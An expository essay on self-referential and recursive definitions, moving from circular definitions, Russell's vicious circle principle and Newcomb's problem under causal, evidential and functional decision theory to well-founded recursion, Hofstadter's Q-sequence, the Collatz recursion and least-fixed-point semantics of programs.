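# Self-referential definitions in mathematics and programming, and whether a decision theory may define itself in terms of its own outputs

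## What is a self-referential definition, and how can it fail?

A self-referential definition uses the term being defined in the condition that gives its meaning. Mathematicians often use such definitions. For example, they define the Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) by stating that the sequence begins with 0 and 1, and that every later Fibonacci number is the sum of the two Fibonacci numbers before it. The self-reference causes no problem because every number in the sequence can be traced back to the two starting values in finitely many steps.

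Decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose, contains a definition that looks similar. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should regard her choice as the value that a mathematical function returns. To find that value, the function compares what would happen if it returned each of the possible values, and picks the one with the best result. Fibonacci numbers can be defined in terms of other Fibonacci numbers, so a decision theory might also be able to refer to its own output. But some circular definitions pick out nothing and others pick out far too much, so the comparison with Fibonacci settles little until we know why some circular definitions work and others fail.

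### Circular definitions as equations

Bruni (2019), in *Addressing circular definitions via systems of proofs*, writes definitions in the form "x is P ≡ Φ", where P is the new term and Φ is the condition that fixes its meaning. With an ordinary definition, a reader can find what P applies to by checking which objects meet Φ. If P also occurs inside Φ, the reader would already have to know what P applies to in order to do this check. The reader can still treat the definition as an equation and look for a meaning of P that makes the two sides agree.

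An equation can define a number in terms of itself if it has exactly one solution. For example, the only solution to x = 1 + x/2 is 2, since half of 2 is 1 and adding 1 gives 2 again. Mathematicians call 2 a fixed point of the rule "halve x and add 1" because the rule maps 2 to itself. The equation x = x + 1 fails as a definition because no number satisfies it, and x = x fails because every number does. All three equations have x on both sides, so circularity can't be the reason two of them fail.

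The same test applies to sentences. Let v be the truth value of the Liar, "this sentence is false", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The Liar is true if it is false and false if it is true, so v = 1 − v. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, but 1/2 does, so whether a solution exists can depend on which values are allowed. For the Truth Teller, "this sentence is true", the equation is v = v, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. The Truth Teller leads to no contradiction, but nothing determines whether it is true.

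Some dictionary definitions are circular in the same way as the Truth Teller. Bruni cites the online Merriam-Webster of January 2018, which described a hill as "lower than a mountain" and a mountain as "higher than a hill". Both entries are correct whether the boundary is 300 metres or 600 metres, so the definitions alone don't determine it. Readers manage in practice because they have seen hills.

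A procedure for computing a self-referentially defined value can also fail to stop, even when the definition is sound. Suppose a programmer turns x = 1 + x/2 into the instruction "to find x, first find x, then halve it and add 1." A computer that follows this literally never returns an answer, because it has to find x before it can find x. Starting from 0 and applying the rule repeatedly gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. These values get arbitrarily close to 2 but, in exact arithmetic, never reach it. Subtracting x/2 from both sides gives x/2 = 1, so x = 2. All three methods use the same equation, so the failure of the first two to stop is a fault of the procedure, not the definition.

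### The ban on vicious circles

In the early twentieth century Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell took a stricter view. Russell had found a paradox in the theory of classes, or collections, involving the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If this class is a member of itself, it fails its own membership condition, and if it is not a member, it meets the condition. The paradox has the same form as the Liar's equation, with membership in place of truth. The definition doesn't name the class, but it generalises over all classes, which would include the one being defined. Poincaré and Russell held that generalising over a collection presupposes everything in it, so such a definition presupposes the thing it should introduce.

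Russell's remedy was the vicious circle principle. One of his formulations, from 1908, was "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection." The logician Kurt Gödel, in *Russell's mathematical logic* (1944), restated it as the principle that no totality can contain members that are definable only in terms of that totality, or members that involve or presuppose it.

The ban stops Russell's paradox, but it also rules out much mathematics that nobody had reason to distrust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Predicative and Impredicative Definitions* gives two examples. One is a standard definition of the natural numbers as the things that have every property that zero has and that passes from each number to the next. The ban excludes this definition because being a natural number is itself such a property. The other is the usual proof that every bounded collection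 of real numbers has a least upper bound, which much of calculus depends on. Hermann Weyl and later Solomon Feferman showed that mathematicians can rebuild a surprising amount without the forbidden definitions, including most of what the empirical sciences need. Gödel argued instead that the success of classical mathematics counts against the ban.

Frank Ramsey gave a simpler reply in 1925. Suppose someone defines Julius as the tallest person in the room. The definition breaks the ban because it generalises over everyone in the room, including Julius. But it is harmless, because it selects a person who already existed and whom one could have identified by pointing. Gödel similarly argued that one cannot construct a thing out of a collection that already contains it, but one can describe an existing thing by its place in such a collection.

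Gödel required the things described to exist independently of the person describing them. Ramsey required only that one could in principle specify them in some other way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in Ramsey's favour. The description "the most beautiful character in the story of Cinderella" picks out Cinderella, and one can accept it without believing that she exists.

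Even a harmless selection can fail in the same ways as an equation. An empty room has no tallest person, and if two people tie for the greatest height, "the tallest" doesn't determine which of them is meant. A worse case arises if selecting someone changes the facts on which the selection depends. Suppose a room holds two men, 180 and 175 centimetres tall, and whoever hears that he is the tallest slouches by 10 centimetres. If the taller man is named, he drops to 170, below the other, and if the shorter man is named, he falls further behind. Both men exist, but neither can be truly called the tallest once he has been named. Ramsey's reply therefore works only if the selection doesn't change the heights. Most choices meet the equivalent condition, since the value of an option doesn't depend on whether one has chosen it. An umbrella, for example, is worth the same in the rain whether or not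 one has decided to take it. Decision theorists have studied the exceptions closely.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

A decision procedure is a rule that takes beliefs, preferences and observations and returns an action. Most theories of what the rule should be start from expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 50. The theories disagree about which probabilities to use, and the standard example of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

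In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent may take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

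Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose the best output for the mathematical function that one's decision procedure computes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*) defends FDT.

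The difference between CDT and EDT comes down to one symbol. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) sets the two rules side by side:

EDT: choose the act a with the largest Σ p(x | a) · U(x)

CDT: choose the act a with the largest Σ p(x | do(a)) · U(x)

Here x is a possible state of the world, U(x) is its utility, and p(x | a) is the probability of x given the news that the agent does a. The expression p(x | do(a)) is the probability of x if something sets the act to a from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes.

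In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is 99% reliable about both kinds of chooser, learning that one has taken only box B makes it 99% likely that the million is there, for an expected $990,000. Learning that one has taken both leaves a 1% chance of the million plus a sure $1,000, for an expected $11,000. So EDT favours taking one box. CDT treats the contents of box B as already settled, so the choice does not affect the probability p that it is full. Taking both boxes then yields an expected p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and taking only box B yields p × $1,000,000. CDT therefore favours taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 more at every value of p.

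An agent who follows FDT takes one box. She reasons that the predictor's forecast is based on an accurate model of the function she is now computing, so if that function outputs "one box", the box is 99% likely to be full. An agent who follows EDT also takes one box, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. EDT recommends against smoking because it would be evidence of having the lesion, whereas FDT recommends smoking because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model anyone's decision.

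Newcomb's problem involves self-reference because the contents of box B depend on what the agent's decision procedure will return. An FDT agent rating her options has to consider the output of the same procedure she is using to rate them. Chapuis (2003), in *An Application of Circular Definitions*, saw the interdependence of decisions as the main obstacle in Newcomb's problem and several similar puzzles, and applied the logic of circular definitions to these problems.

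### A ban on circular reasons

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, extended Russell's ban to decisions. His acyclicity principle allows an agent's reasons for choosing an act to refer to the act, but not to her choosing it. In one of his examples, Adam faces two boxes with $10 in each. He may take one box or both, and a completely trustworthy Mr. Z. has promised him $100 more if he acts irrationally. If taking one box is irrational, it earns $110 against $20 for taking both, which makes it rational. If taking both is irrational, it earns $120, which again makes it rational, so the case, like that of the slouching men, has no solution.

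Gaifman also considers the opposite promise, $100 for acting rationally. Suppose opening the second box would cost Adam $11. If paying is rational, it brings the bonus and is worth it, and if paying is not rational, it brings no bonus and is not worth it. Each assumption confirms itself, as with the Truth Teller. Gaifman's answer is that Adam should ignore the bonus when deliberating under either promise. Adam should then take both boxes under the first promise, and under the second he should spend no more than $10 on opening the second box.

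As a cure for paradox, this is too broad in the same way as Russell's ban, because it removes circular reasons that lead to exactly one answer along with those that lead to none. But Gaifman argues for it on grounds independent of the paradoxes. He says that an agent can bring about an act but not her own reasons, so it makes no sense to choose an act for the sake of choosing it. He allows an exception for signalling, as when someone meets a friend at the airport so that she will know he chose to come. Newcomb's predictor also has a belief about the agent's choice, but formed it before the agent chose. Defenders of CDT and FDT disagree about whether a present choice can bear on that earlier belief in any sense that matters.

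The forum post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* raises a more practical objection. People constantly make decisions in light of what others expect them to do, both in diplomacy and in the board game Diplomacy, and a theory that excludes all foreknowledge of one's own choices cannot handle such cases. The post calls for a narrower restriction, like the modern axioms of set theory that limit which classes a condition may define, but does not propose one.

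### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about self-reference in decision theory often confuse three questions: whether the definition is well formed, whether the procedure halts with one answer, and whether that answer is justified. A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. For example, the definition x = 1 + x/2 is well formed, but a computer that follows it literally never halts. A program that prints 7 does halt, and its output satisfies x = x, but that equation gives no reason to print 7 rather than 8.

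*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* argues that programs handle self-reference without confusion, since a programmer can let the predictor and the agent call the same function. That bears on whether FDT's definition is well formed and whether its procedure halts. A recent critique, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, raises two objections that don't concern circularity. The first is that nothing determines what else would be different if a mathematical function had a different output. FDT's definition would then be like x = x, which contains too little information to fix an answer. The second is that the advice FDT is supposed to give is often absurd, an objection that would stand even if the definition were flawless and every computation finished on time. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine an agent who always picks the act that comes first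 alphabetically. Her rule is well formed and always gives her a single answer, but she has no good reason to follow it.

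## When does a recursive definition fix exactly one function?

A recursive definition defines a function by giving some of its values in terms of others of its values. The usual first example is the factorial function, written n!, which multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to n, so that 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Its recursive definition has two lines:

0! = 1

n! = n × (n − 1)! for every n ≥ 1

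The first line is a base case, which gives the function's value for one input without referring to its other values. The second line is the recursive step. To find 4!, a reader applies the recursive step four times, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 0!, and then replaces 0! with 1. Every whole number is finitely many steps above 0, so the same method works for every input.

The recursive step for the Fibonacci numbers, F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2), uses two earlier values, so it needs two base cases, F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. F(10) depends only on the ten values from F(0) to F(9). A program that follows the definition literally and stores no results recalculates the small values each time they come up, but it still finds F(10) in 177 calls.

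### Removing a base case

If we delete the line 0! = 1 and keep the recursive step for n ≥ 1, the equation f(n) = n × f(n − 1) has a solution for every choice of f(0). If f(0) = c, the values are c, c, 2c, 6c, 24c and so on, and the factorial is just the case c = 1. The Fibonacci rule also has many solutions. If we keep F(1) = 1 but set F(0) = 2, we get the Lucas numbers, which begin 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11. Without base cases, then, these definitions allow too many solutions, as the Truth Teller does.

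If a programmer forgets the base case, the program usually goes past 0 to −1, −2 and so on, and never returns an answer. The equation may still fix some values. If f(n) = n × f(n − 1) holds for all integers, then f(0) = 0 × f(−1), which is 0 whatever f(−1) is. So f(1) = 0, f(2) = 0 and so on. These are the wrong values for the factorial function, but the equation allows no others for n ≥ 0.

### Well-founded relations

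The recursive definitions of factorial and Fibonacci each fix exactly one function because counting down through the whole numbers always comes to an end. A relation is called well-founded if it has the same property, meaning that no chain of ever smaller elements goes on for ever. "Smaller" can refer to any relation between the elements and need not involve numerical size.

An equivalent definition is that every non-empty subset has a minimal element, meaning one with no member of the subset below it. If some non-empty subset had no minimal element, one could start anywhere in it and keep choosing lower members forever. Conversely, the members of an endless descending chain form a subset with no minimal element.

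The positive whole numbers are well-founded by size. They are also well-founded if "smaller" means "divides and is not equal to", as in the chain 12, 6, 3, 1. The integers are not well-founded by size, because the chain −1, −2, −3, … descends forever. The non-negative fractions are not well-founded by size either, because the chain 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … also descends forever. These fractions have a smallest element, 0, but a recursion that halves a positive input never reaches a base case at 0.

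Well-foundedness requires every descending chain to be finite, but it doesn't limit how long the chains can be. For example, suppose we add one new element, ω, above all the whole numbers. A chain that starts at ω must go next to some whole number n, after which it has at most n more steps. Every chain from ω therefore ends, but the chains have no maximum length because n can be any whole number.

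Well-founded relations also allow proof by well-founded induction. To prove that everything in the ordering has some property, it is enough to prove that each x has it whenever everything below x does. If there were exceptions, there would be a minimal one, m. Everything below m would have the property, so m would have it too, which is a contradiction.

### The recursion theorem

The recursion theorem turns these observations into a general guarantee. Let X be a set with a well-founded relation. Let G be a rule that takes an element x of X, together with any function g on the elements below x, and returns a value. Then exactly one function f on X satisfies

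f(x) = G(x, f restricted to what lies below x) for every x in X.

For the factorial function, G(0, g) = 1 and G(n, g) = n × g(n − 1) for n ≥ 1. The theorem doesn't list base cases separately, because nothing lies below a minimal element and G must return a value there without using g. G may also use any or all of g's values. For example, the prime numbers can be defined by the rule that a whole number n ≥ 2 is prime if and only if no smaller prime divides it. Nothing in the domain is smaller than 2, so 2 is prime, and whether 97 is prime depends on which of the numbers from 2 to 96 are prime.

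The proof builds f from partial solutions. Call a subset of X closed if it contains everything below each of its members. A partial solution is a function on a closed subset that satisfies the equation at every member of that subset. For example, the function defined only on {0, 1, 2}, with values 1, 1 and 2 respectively, is a partial solution for factorial.

Any two partial solutions p and q agree wherever both have values. Suppose they didn't, and let m be a minimal element at which they differ. Everything below m lies in both closed subsets, and p and q agree there because m is minimal. G therefore has the same inputs in both cases and returns the same value, so p(m) = q(m), which contradicts the choice of m.

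Let f be the union of all the partial solutions, so that f has a value at x whenever some partial solution does. Since any two partial solutions agree wherever both are defined, f has at most one value at each x. It also satisfies the equation wherever it has a value, because the partial solution that gives f(x) also gives the values of f below x.

We still have to show that f has a value everywhere. If it doesn't, let m be a minimal element without one. Then f has a value at everything below m, so we can extend f by giving m the value G(m, f restricted to what lies below m). The extended function is a partial solution that includes m. But f already contains every partial solution, so it must have a value at m, which is a contradiction. Any function on X that satisfies the equation is also a partial solution, so it agrees with f everywhere.

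The equation has f on both sides, but the proof never uses a value of f before establishing it. The definition of f is still circular in the way Russell banned, because it defines f as the union of all the partial solutions, and f is one of them. Ramsey's reply covers this case, because selecting f from the collection doesn't change any of the functions in it. For the whole numbers, one can avoid the circle by using only partial solutions on finite stretches from 0 to n. Then f(n) is the value at n of the solution on that stretch, and f is not in the collection because it covers all the whole numbers.

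The same proof works for the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with the infinite ordinals ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, because every non-empty set of ordinals has a least member. Recursion on the ordinals is called transfinite recursion. Such definitions usually have a third clause for ordinals like ω that don't come immediately after another ordinal. To define addition, for example, we set α + 0 = α and let α + (β + 1) be the next ordinal after α + β. The third clause makes α + ω the least ordinal that is at least as large as each of α + 0, α + 1, α + 2 and so on. Under this definition, 1 + ω = ω, but ω + 1 is larger than ω. Although α + ω depends on infinitely many earlier values, the definition still fixes exactly one function, because each chain of dependence is finite.

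### When "smaller" does not mean a smaller number

The Ackermann function takes two whole numbers and often calls itself on larger ones:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1) for m ≥ 1

A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)) for m ≥ 1 and n ≥ 1

Computing A(2, 1) requires A(2, 0), which equals A(1, 1), which is 3. The last line then gives A(2, 1) = A(1, 3) = 5, so the second input has risen from 1 to 3. The rise is much steeper for larger inputs. A(4, 1) equals A(3, 13), which is 65,533, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

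The definition is still sound, which we can show by putting the pairs in dictionary order. One pair comes before another if its first number is smaller, or if the first numbers are equal and its second number is smaller. In a descending chain of pairs, the first number can drop only finitely many times. While the first number stays the same, the second can also drop only finitely many times, so every descending chain ends. In the last line of the definition, the inner call uses (m, n − 1), which comes before (m, n) because its second number is smaller. The outer call's pair also comes before (m, n), whatever value the inner call returns, because its first number is m − 1. The recursion theorem therefore applies.

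Dictionary order works here because every pair has the same length. It is not well-founded when words can have any length, since "b" comes after "ab", which comes after "aab", and so on forever.

The computer scientist John McCarthy devised a function on the integers that looks even less promising:

M(n) = n − 10 if n > 100

M(n) = M(M(n + 11)) if n ≤ 100

For example, M(99) = M(M(110)), and M(110) = 100, so M(99) = M(100). Then M(100) = M(M(111)), and M(111) = 101, so M(100) = M(101) = 91. The answer is 91 for all inputs up to 100, which is why people call M the 91 function.

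To prove this, we give each n ≤ 100 the measure 101 − n and each n > 100 the measure 0. One input counts as smaller than another if its measure is smaller, so among inputs up to 100, larger numbers count as smaller. This relation is well-founded because the measures are whole numbers. We then take any n ≤ 100 and assume that M returns 91 for every input m with n < m ≤ 100.

If n is from 90 to 100, then n + 11 is above 100, so M(n + 11) = n + 1 and M(n) = M(n + 1). For n = 100 this is M(101) = 91, and for the other values M(n + 1) = 91 by assumption. If n is below 90, then n + 11 is at most 100 and has a smaller measure than n, so M(n + 11) = 91 by assumption. Then M(n) = M(91), and since 91 also has a smaller measure than n, M(91) = 91 by assumption.

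This proof had to show more than the one for the Ackermann function. If M(110) were 50 instead of 100, calculating M(99) would require M(50), which has a larger measure than M(99). The measure decreases from call to call only because of the values M returns, so the same induction has to prove both that M has a value and what that value is. Termination checkers search for measures of this sort, and nested calls like McCarthy's make the search harder.

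The same method gives a shorter proof for a sequence by Douglas Hofstadter, defined by h(0) = 0 and h(n) = n − h(h(n − 1)), which begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3. The inner value h(n − 1) is used as a position in the sequence, so the term at that position must already be defined. Suppose that 0 ≤ h(k) ≤ k for every k below n. Then h(n − 1) lies between 0 and n − 1, so h(h(n − 1)) is defined and also lies between 0 and n − 1. Subtracting it from n gives a number between 1 and n, so the bound holds for n too, and by induction every term is defined.

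### Hofstadter's Q-sequence

Hofstadter's book also contains a sequence for which nobody has found such a bound. Its rule is

Q(n) = Q(n − Q(n − 1)) + Q(n − Q(n − 2)) for n ≥ 3, with Q(1) = Q(2) = 1.

Rosetta Code's *Hofstadter Q sequence* explains the rule by comparison with Fibonacci. Each new term in both sequences is the sum of two earlier terms, but in Q the two preceding terms are the distances to count back to find the terms to add. For n = 6, both preceding terms are 3, so Q(6) = Q(3) + Q(3) = 4. The sequence starts 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, and its 1000th term is 502.

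The recursion theorem doesn't show that this rule defines exactly one function, even though Q(n) uses only earlier terms and the positive whole numbers are well-founded. The theorem requires G to return a value for any function g on the earlier positions, and this rule doesn't always do so. If Q(n − 1) were n or more, n − Q(n − 1) would be 0 or negative, and there is no term at such a position. With starting values 1 and 3, the rule fails at the third term, because Q(3) = Q(3 − 3) + Q(3 − 1) and there is no Q(0).

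The same rule can also fail much later. With starting values 1 through 8, it produces 420 terms. The 420th is 430, so the 421st would need a term at position −9. If the starting values are 1 through N, with N at least 21, the sequence stops after N + 28 terms. A long run of computed terms is therefore weak evidence that such a sequence continues forever.

For the standard start, Q(n) has a value at every n if and only if Q(n) never exceeds n. The induction that worked for h fails here, because assuming Q(k) ≤ k for all earlier k gives only Q(n) ≤ 2n − Q(n − 1) − Q(n − 2). At n = 51 the two preceding terms are 25 and 24, so this bound is 53. The actual value is 30, but ruling out a value above n at every n would require knowing much more about how the terms behave. They are erratic even early on. OEIS's *Hofstadter Q-sequence*, an entry in the standard online catalogue of integer sequences,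 gives 32 as the 48th term and 24 as the 49th.

It is still unknown whether Q(n) exists for every positive n, according to MathWorld's *Hofstadter's Q-Sequence*, which cites a 2026 paper by Deane and Gentile. *A Two-Variable Zeta Function for a Parity-Perturbed Hofstadter Q-Recursion* (September 2026) also describes basic questions about the whole sequence as unsolved.

Mathematicians have solved the problem for some close relatives of Q. One has the same two starting values but adds 1 to the right-hand side when n is even and subtracts 1 when n is odd. *A Two-Variable Zeta Function for a Parity-Perturbed Hofstadter Q-Recursion* reports that Cloitre proved that this sequence has a value at every n and that its terms grow like n/2. *Certified Finite-State Induction for a Perturbed Hofstadter Recursion* (Mantovanelli, 2026) gives a computer proof that every term exists. The proof reduces the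 infinite induction to a finite certificate, which independent programs check.

In *An Odd-Arch Family of Perturbed Hofstadter Q-Recursions*, Mantovanelli (2026) found infinitely many more sequences that continue forever, this time with (−1)^n subtracted. The simplest has seven base cases, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, and the rule takes over at the eighth term. The first five alone wouldn't be enough, because the rule would then make the sixth term 5 instead of 3, which would change which terms the later steps use. Mantovanelli first builds a complete sequence from strings of zeros and ones, without using the recurrence, and shows that its nth term always lies between 1 and n. He then proves existence by checking that this sequence obeys the recurrence and that every position the rule needs lies between 1 and n − 1. Uniqueness follows because the rule allows only one next term once the earlier terms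 are fixed.

The recursion theorem applies to Q if we add a clause setting Q(n) = 0 whenever the rule needs a position outside the range from 1 to n − 1. G then returns a value in every case, so the theorem guarantees exactly one sequence on all the positive whole numbers. The open question is now whether the extra clause is ever used.

### The Collatz rule

The Collatz rule, which Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937, halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 12, it gives 12, 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Written as a recursion, the number of steps a starting number needs is

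C(1) = 0

C(n) = 1 + C(n/2) if n is even

C(n) = 1 + C(3n + 1) if n is odd and greater than 1

So C(12) = 9. C(27) is 111, and the numbers starting from 27 climb as high as 9,232, so numerical size can't serve as a measure. The number of steps remaining would work perfectly, since it falls by 1 each time, but that number is C(n) itself, whose existence we are trying to prove.

The Collatz recursion can't call a position that doesn't exist, as Q might, because every call is to a positive whole number. But its calls might never reach 1. They might return to an earlier number, as they do if we extend the rule to negative integers. There, −1 leads to −2, which leads back to −1, so C(−1) would have to equal C(−1) + 2, and no number satisfies that. Or the calls might continue through new numbers without end. C would then have to fall by 1 at each step forever, which is impossible for a whole number.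 So the equations for C have a solution that gives a whole number for every positive n if and only if the Collatz conjecture is true.

Suppose the recursion adds nothing at each step, so that K(1) = 1 and, for n > 1, K(n) = K(n/2) if n is even and K(3n + 1) if n is odd. The function that is always 1 satisfies these equations whether or not the conjecture is true. But if some starting number never reached 1, we could give K the value 7 there and at every number connected to it by the rule, and the equations would still hold. In that case C would have no solution, like the equation x = x + 1, and K would have more than one, like x = x.

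The full conjecture remains open, though computers have confirmed it for every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10^21. On the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that it may be the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain. ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, carries a September 2026 proof by Lech Mazur that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1. More exactly, there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every large enough X, at least cX of the positive whole numbers n below X reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. Earlier lower bounds on how many numbers reach 1 allowed the proportion to shrink towards zero. The new result still allows infinitely many exceptions, and even one would mean that C does not have a value everywhere.

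### Unique solutions without well-foundedness

The recursion theorem would be false without its assumption of well-foundedness. Suppose f is defined on the negative integers, ordered by size, and f(x) is 1 if some smaller number has the value 1, and 0 otherwise. The function that is always 0 satisfies this rule, and so does the function that is always 1. If we change the rule so that f(x) is 1 when every smaller number has the value 0, and 0 otherwise, no function satisfies it. If f(−5) = 1, then every number below −5 has the value 0, including −6. But every number below −6 also has the value 0, so f(−6) = 1, a contradiction. The same argument rules out the value 1 for every other number. Every value must therefore be 0, but then the rule makes every value 1. In 1993, the philosopher Stephen Yablo used this pattern for a version of the Liar in which each sentence in an endless list is about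 only the later sentences.

No value in these two examples depends on itself, so avoiding direct circles isn't enough to ensure that a definition fixes exactly one function. The first example generalizes to any relation that isn't well-founded. One solution is 0 everywhere, and another is 1 at exactly the elements that start an endless descending chain. So the theorem holds for every rule G only if the relation is well-founded.

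A particular rule can fix a unique value even if its chain of dependence never ends. The equation x = 1 + x/2 defines x in terms of itself, yet its only solution is 2. Likewise, the factorial rule f(n) = n · f(n − 1), applied to all the integers without a base case, fixes f(0) at 0, because f(−1) is multiplied by 0. The recursion theorem wouldn't cover a decision procedure that needed its own output as an input, just as it doesn't cover the equation for x, but that alone wouldn't show that the procedure had no solution or more than one.

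A recursive definition with no base case can sometimes fix exactly one function if we restrict the permitted values. Let s(n) = 1 + s(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n. Each value depends on the next, so the recursion never ends. The equation has infinitely many solutions, given by s(n) = 2 + c × 2^n for any number c. If we also require s to be bounded, only s(n) = 2 remains. The difference between any two different solutions doubles each time n increases by 1, so at least one of them must be unbounded.

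## What does a program mean if it calls itself and may never stop?

Most programming languages accept recursive definitions without any proof that the recursion ends. Python will run a short recursive program that counts Collatz steps, although nobody knows whether it returns an answer for every starting number. We can't use the recursion theorem to determine which function such a program computes, because the theorem covers only calls that go down a well-founded relation. We need a way to give every recursive program a meaning, including programs that never stop on some inputs.

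The usual method is to let a program denote a partial function, which is a function that may have no value for some inputs. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Comments on the Tucker and Noonan book* (2006) gives a small example:

g(0) = 0

g(1) = 1

g(n) = g(n − 3) for every other integer n

Here g(7) = g(4) = g(1) = 1. But g(5) calls g(2), which calls g(−1), then g(−4), and so on forever. The program therefore denotes the partial function that is 0 at 0, 3, 6 and so on, 1 at 1, 4, 7 and so on, and undefined at every other integer. Taylor, in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, describes this approach as accepting non-termination as a value in its own right. That lets us read recursive programs as equations again.

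### Factorial as a series of approximations

Let p be any partial function on the whole numbers. The following rule F turns p into another partial function, F(p):

F(p)(0) = 1

F(p)(n) = n × p(n − 1) for n ≥ 1

If p has no value at n − 1, then F(p) has no value at n. F isn't recursive, because its definition refers to p but not to F itself. The factorial function is a fixed point of F, because applying F to it gives the factorial function back.

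We can also reach factorial without knowing it in advance. Let p₀ be the nowhere-defined function, which has no value for any input, and apply F repeatedly to get p₁ = F(p₀), p₂ = F(p₁) and so on. The table shows p₀ to p₄, with a dash for "no value".

| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | – | – | – | – | – |
| p₁ | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| p₂ | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
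| p₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| p₄ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | – |

Each row keeps the values of the row above and adds one more. The row for p₄ also lists the values the factorial program can compute with at most four nested calls, counting the first. The value at each n first appears at stage n + 1, so the rows together give the whole factorial function. For the program g, the first stage has values at 0 and 1, the second adds values at 3 and 4, and no stage has a value at 2.

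### The least-fixed-point theorem

To state the general theorem, we first order the partial functions. We write p ⊑ q if q has every value that p has, and possibly more. The function with no values is below all the others. In an increasing chain p₀ ⊑ p₁ ⊑ p₂ ⊑ …, later functions never change an earlier value, so we can collect all the values into one partial function, the limit of the chain.

A rule F is monotone if p ⊑ q always implies F(p) ⊑ F(q). It is continuous if it is monotone and applying F to the limit of a chain p₀ ⊑ p₁ ⊑ p₂ ⊑ … always gives the limit of F(p₀), F(p₁), F(p₂) and so on. For partial functions on the whole numbers, a monotone rule is continuous exactly when each value of F(p) depends on only finitely many values of p. Recursive programs give continuous rules because a computation that finishes makes only finitely many calls.

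If F is continuous, the limit of the chain that starts from the nowhere-defined function is the least fixed point of F, meaning that it lies below every other fixed point. This theorem is usually named after the logician Stephen Kleene.

Since p₀ lies below everything, p₀ ⊑ p₁. Applying F to both sides gives p₁ ⊑ p₂, then p₂ ⊑ p₃, and so on, so the approximations form a chain. By continuity, applying F to the chain's limit gives the limit of p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. This is the same limit, because leaving out p₀ removes no values, so the limit is a fixed point. Let q be any fixed point. Since p₀ ⊑ q, we have p₁ = F(p₀) ⊑ F(q) = q, and in the same way every later approximation lies below q. Their limit therefore lies below q too.

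Nanjing University's *Denotational Semantics* introduces the ordering because an arbitrary rule may have no fixed point, or more than one. For example, let H(p) have the value 0 wherever p has no value, and no value wherever p has one. A fixed point of H would have a value at n exactly when it had no value at n, which is the same kind of contradiction as the Liar paradox. H isn't monotone, and no program could compute it, because the program would have to detect that a call would never return.

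A monotone rule that isn't continuous still has a least fixed point, but reaching it may take more than the usual infinite series of steps. Suppose we extend the factorial rule so that F(p) also has the value 7 at −1 if p has a value at every whole number. No approximation in the chain has a value at every whole number, so the chain's limit is the factorial function with no value at −1. Applying F once more adds the 7. Continuing to apply a rule after infinitely many steps is an example of transfinite recursion.

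### Equations with many solutions or none

The equation f(n) = f(n) gives the rule F(p) = p, so every partial function is a fixed point. But the chain starts at the nowhere-defined function and stays there, so the program denotes that function. An example from Nanjing University is a loop that keeps adding 1 to x and never ends. Its equation only requires that running the loop give the same result as adding 1 to x and then running the loop. Any function that gives the same result for every starting value of x satisfies this equation.

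The equation f(n) = f(n) + 1 gives the rule F(p)(n) = p(n) + 1. No number equals itself plus 1, so no total function, meaning one with a value for every input, satisfies the equation. The only fixed point of F is the function that is undefined for every input.

Both programs run forever, so they rightly have the same meaning as programs. But the least fixed point alone doesn't show whether an equation had more than one total solution or none. Similarly, in the least fixed point of Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, neither the Truth Teller nor the Liar has a truth value.

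The least fixed point can also omit a solution that a mathematician would accept. The equation x = 1 + x/2 has the solution 2, but a program that follows it literally denotes "no value". Likewise, if the factorial rule has no base case and applies to all the integers, its value must be 0 at every n ≥ 0. The program never gets to multiply by 0, though, because it keeps calling itself on smaller numbers.

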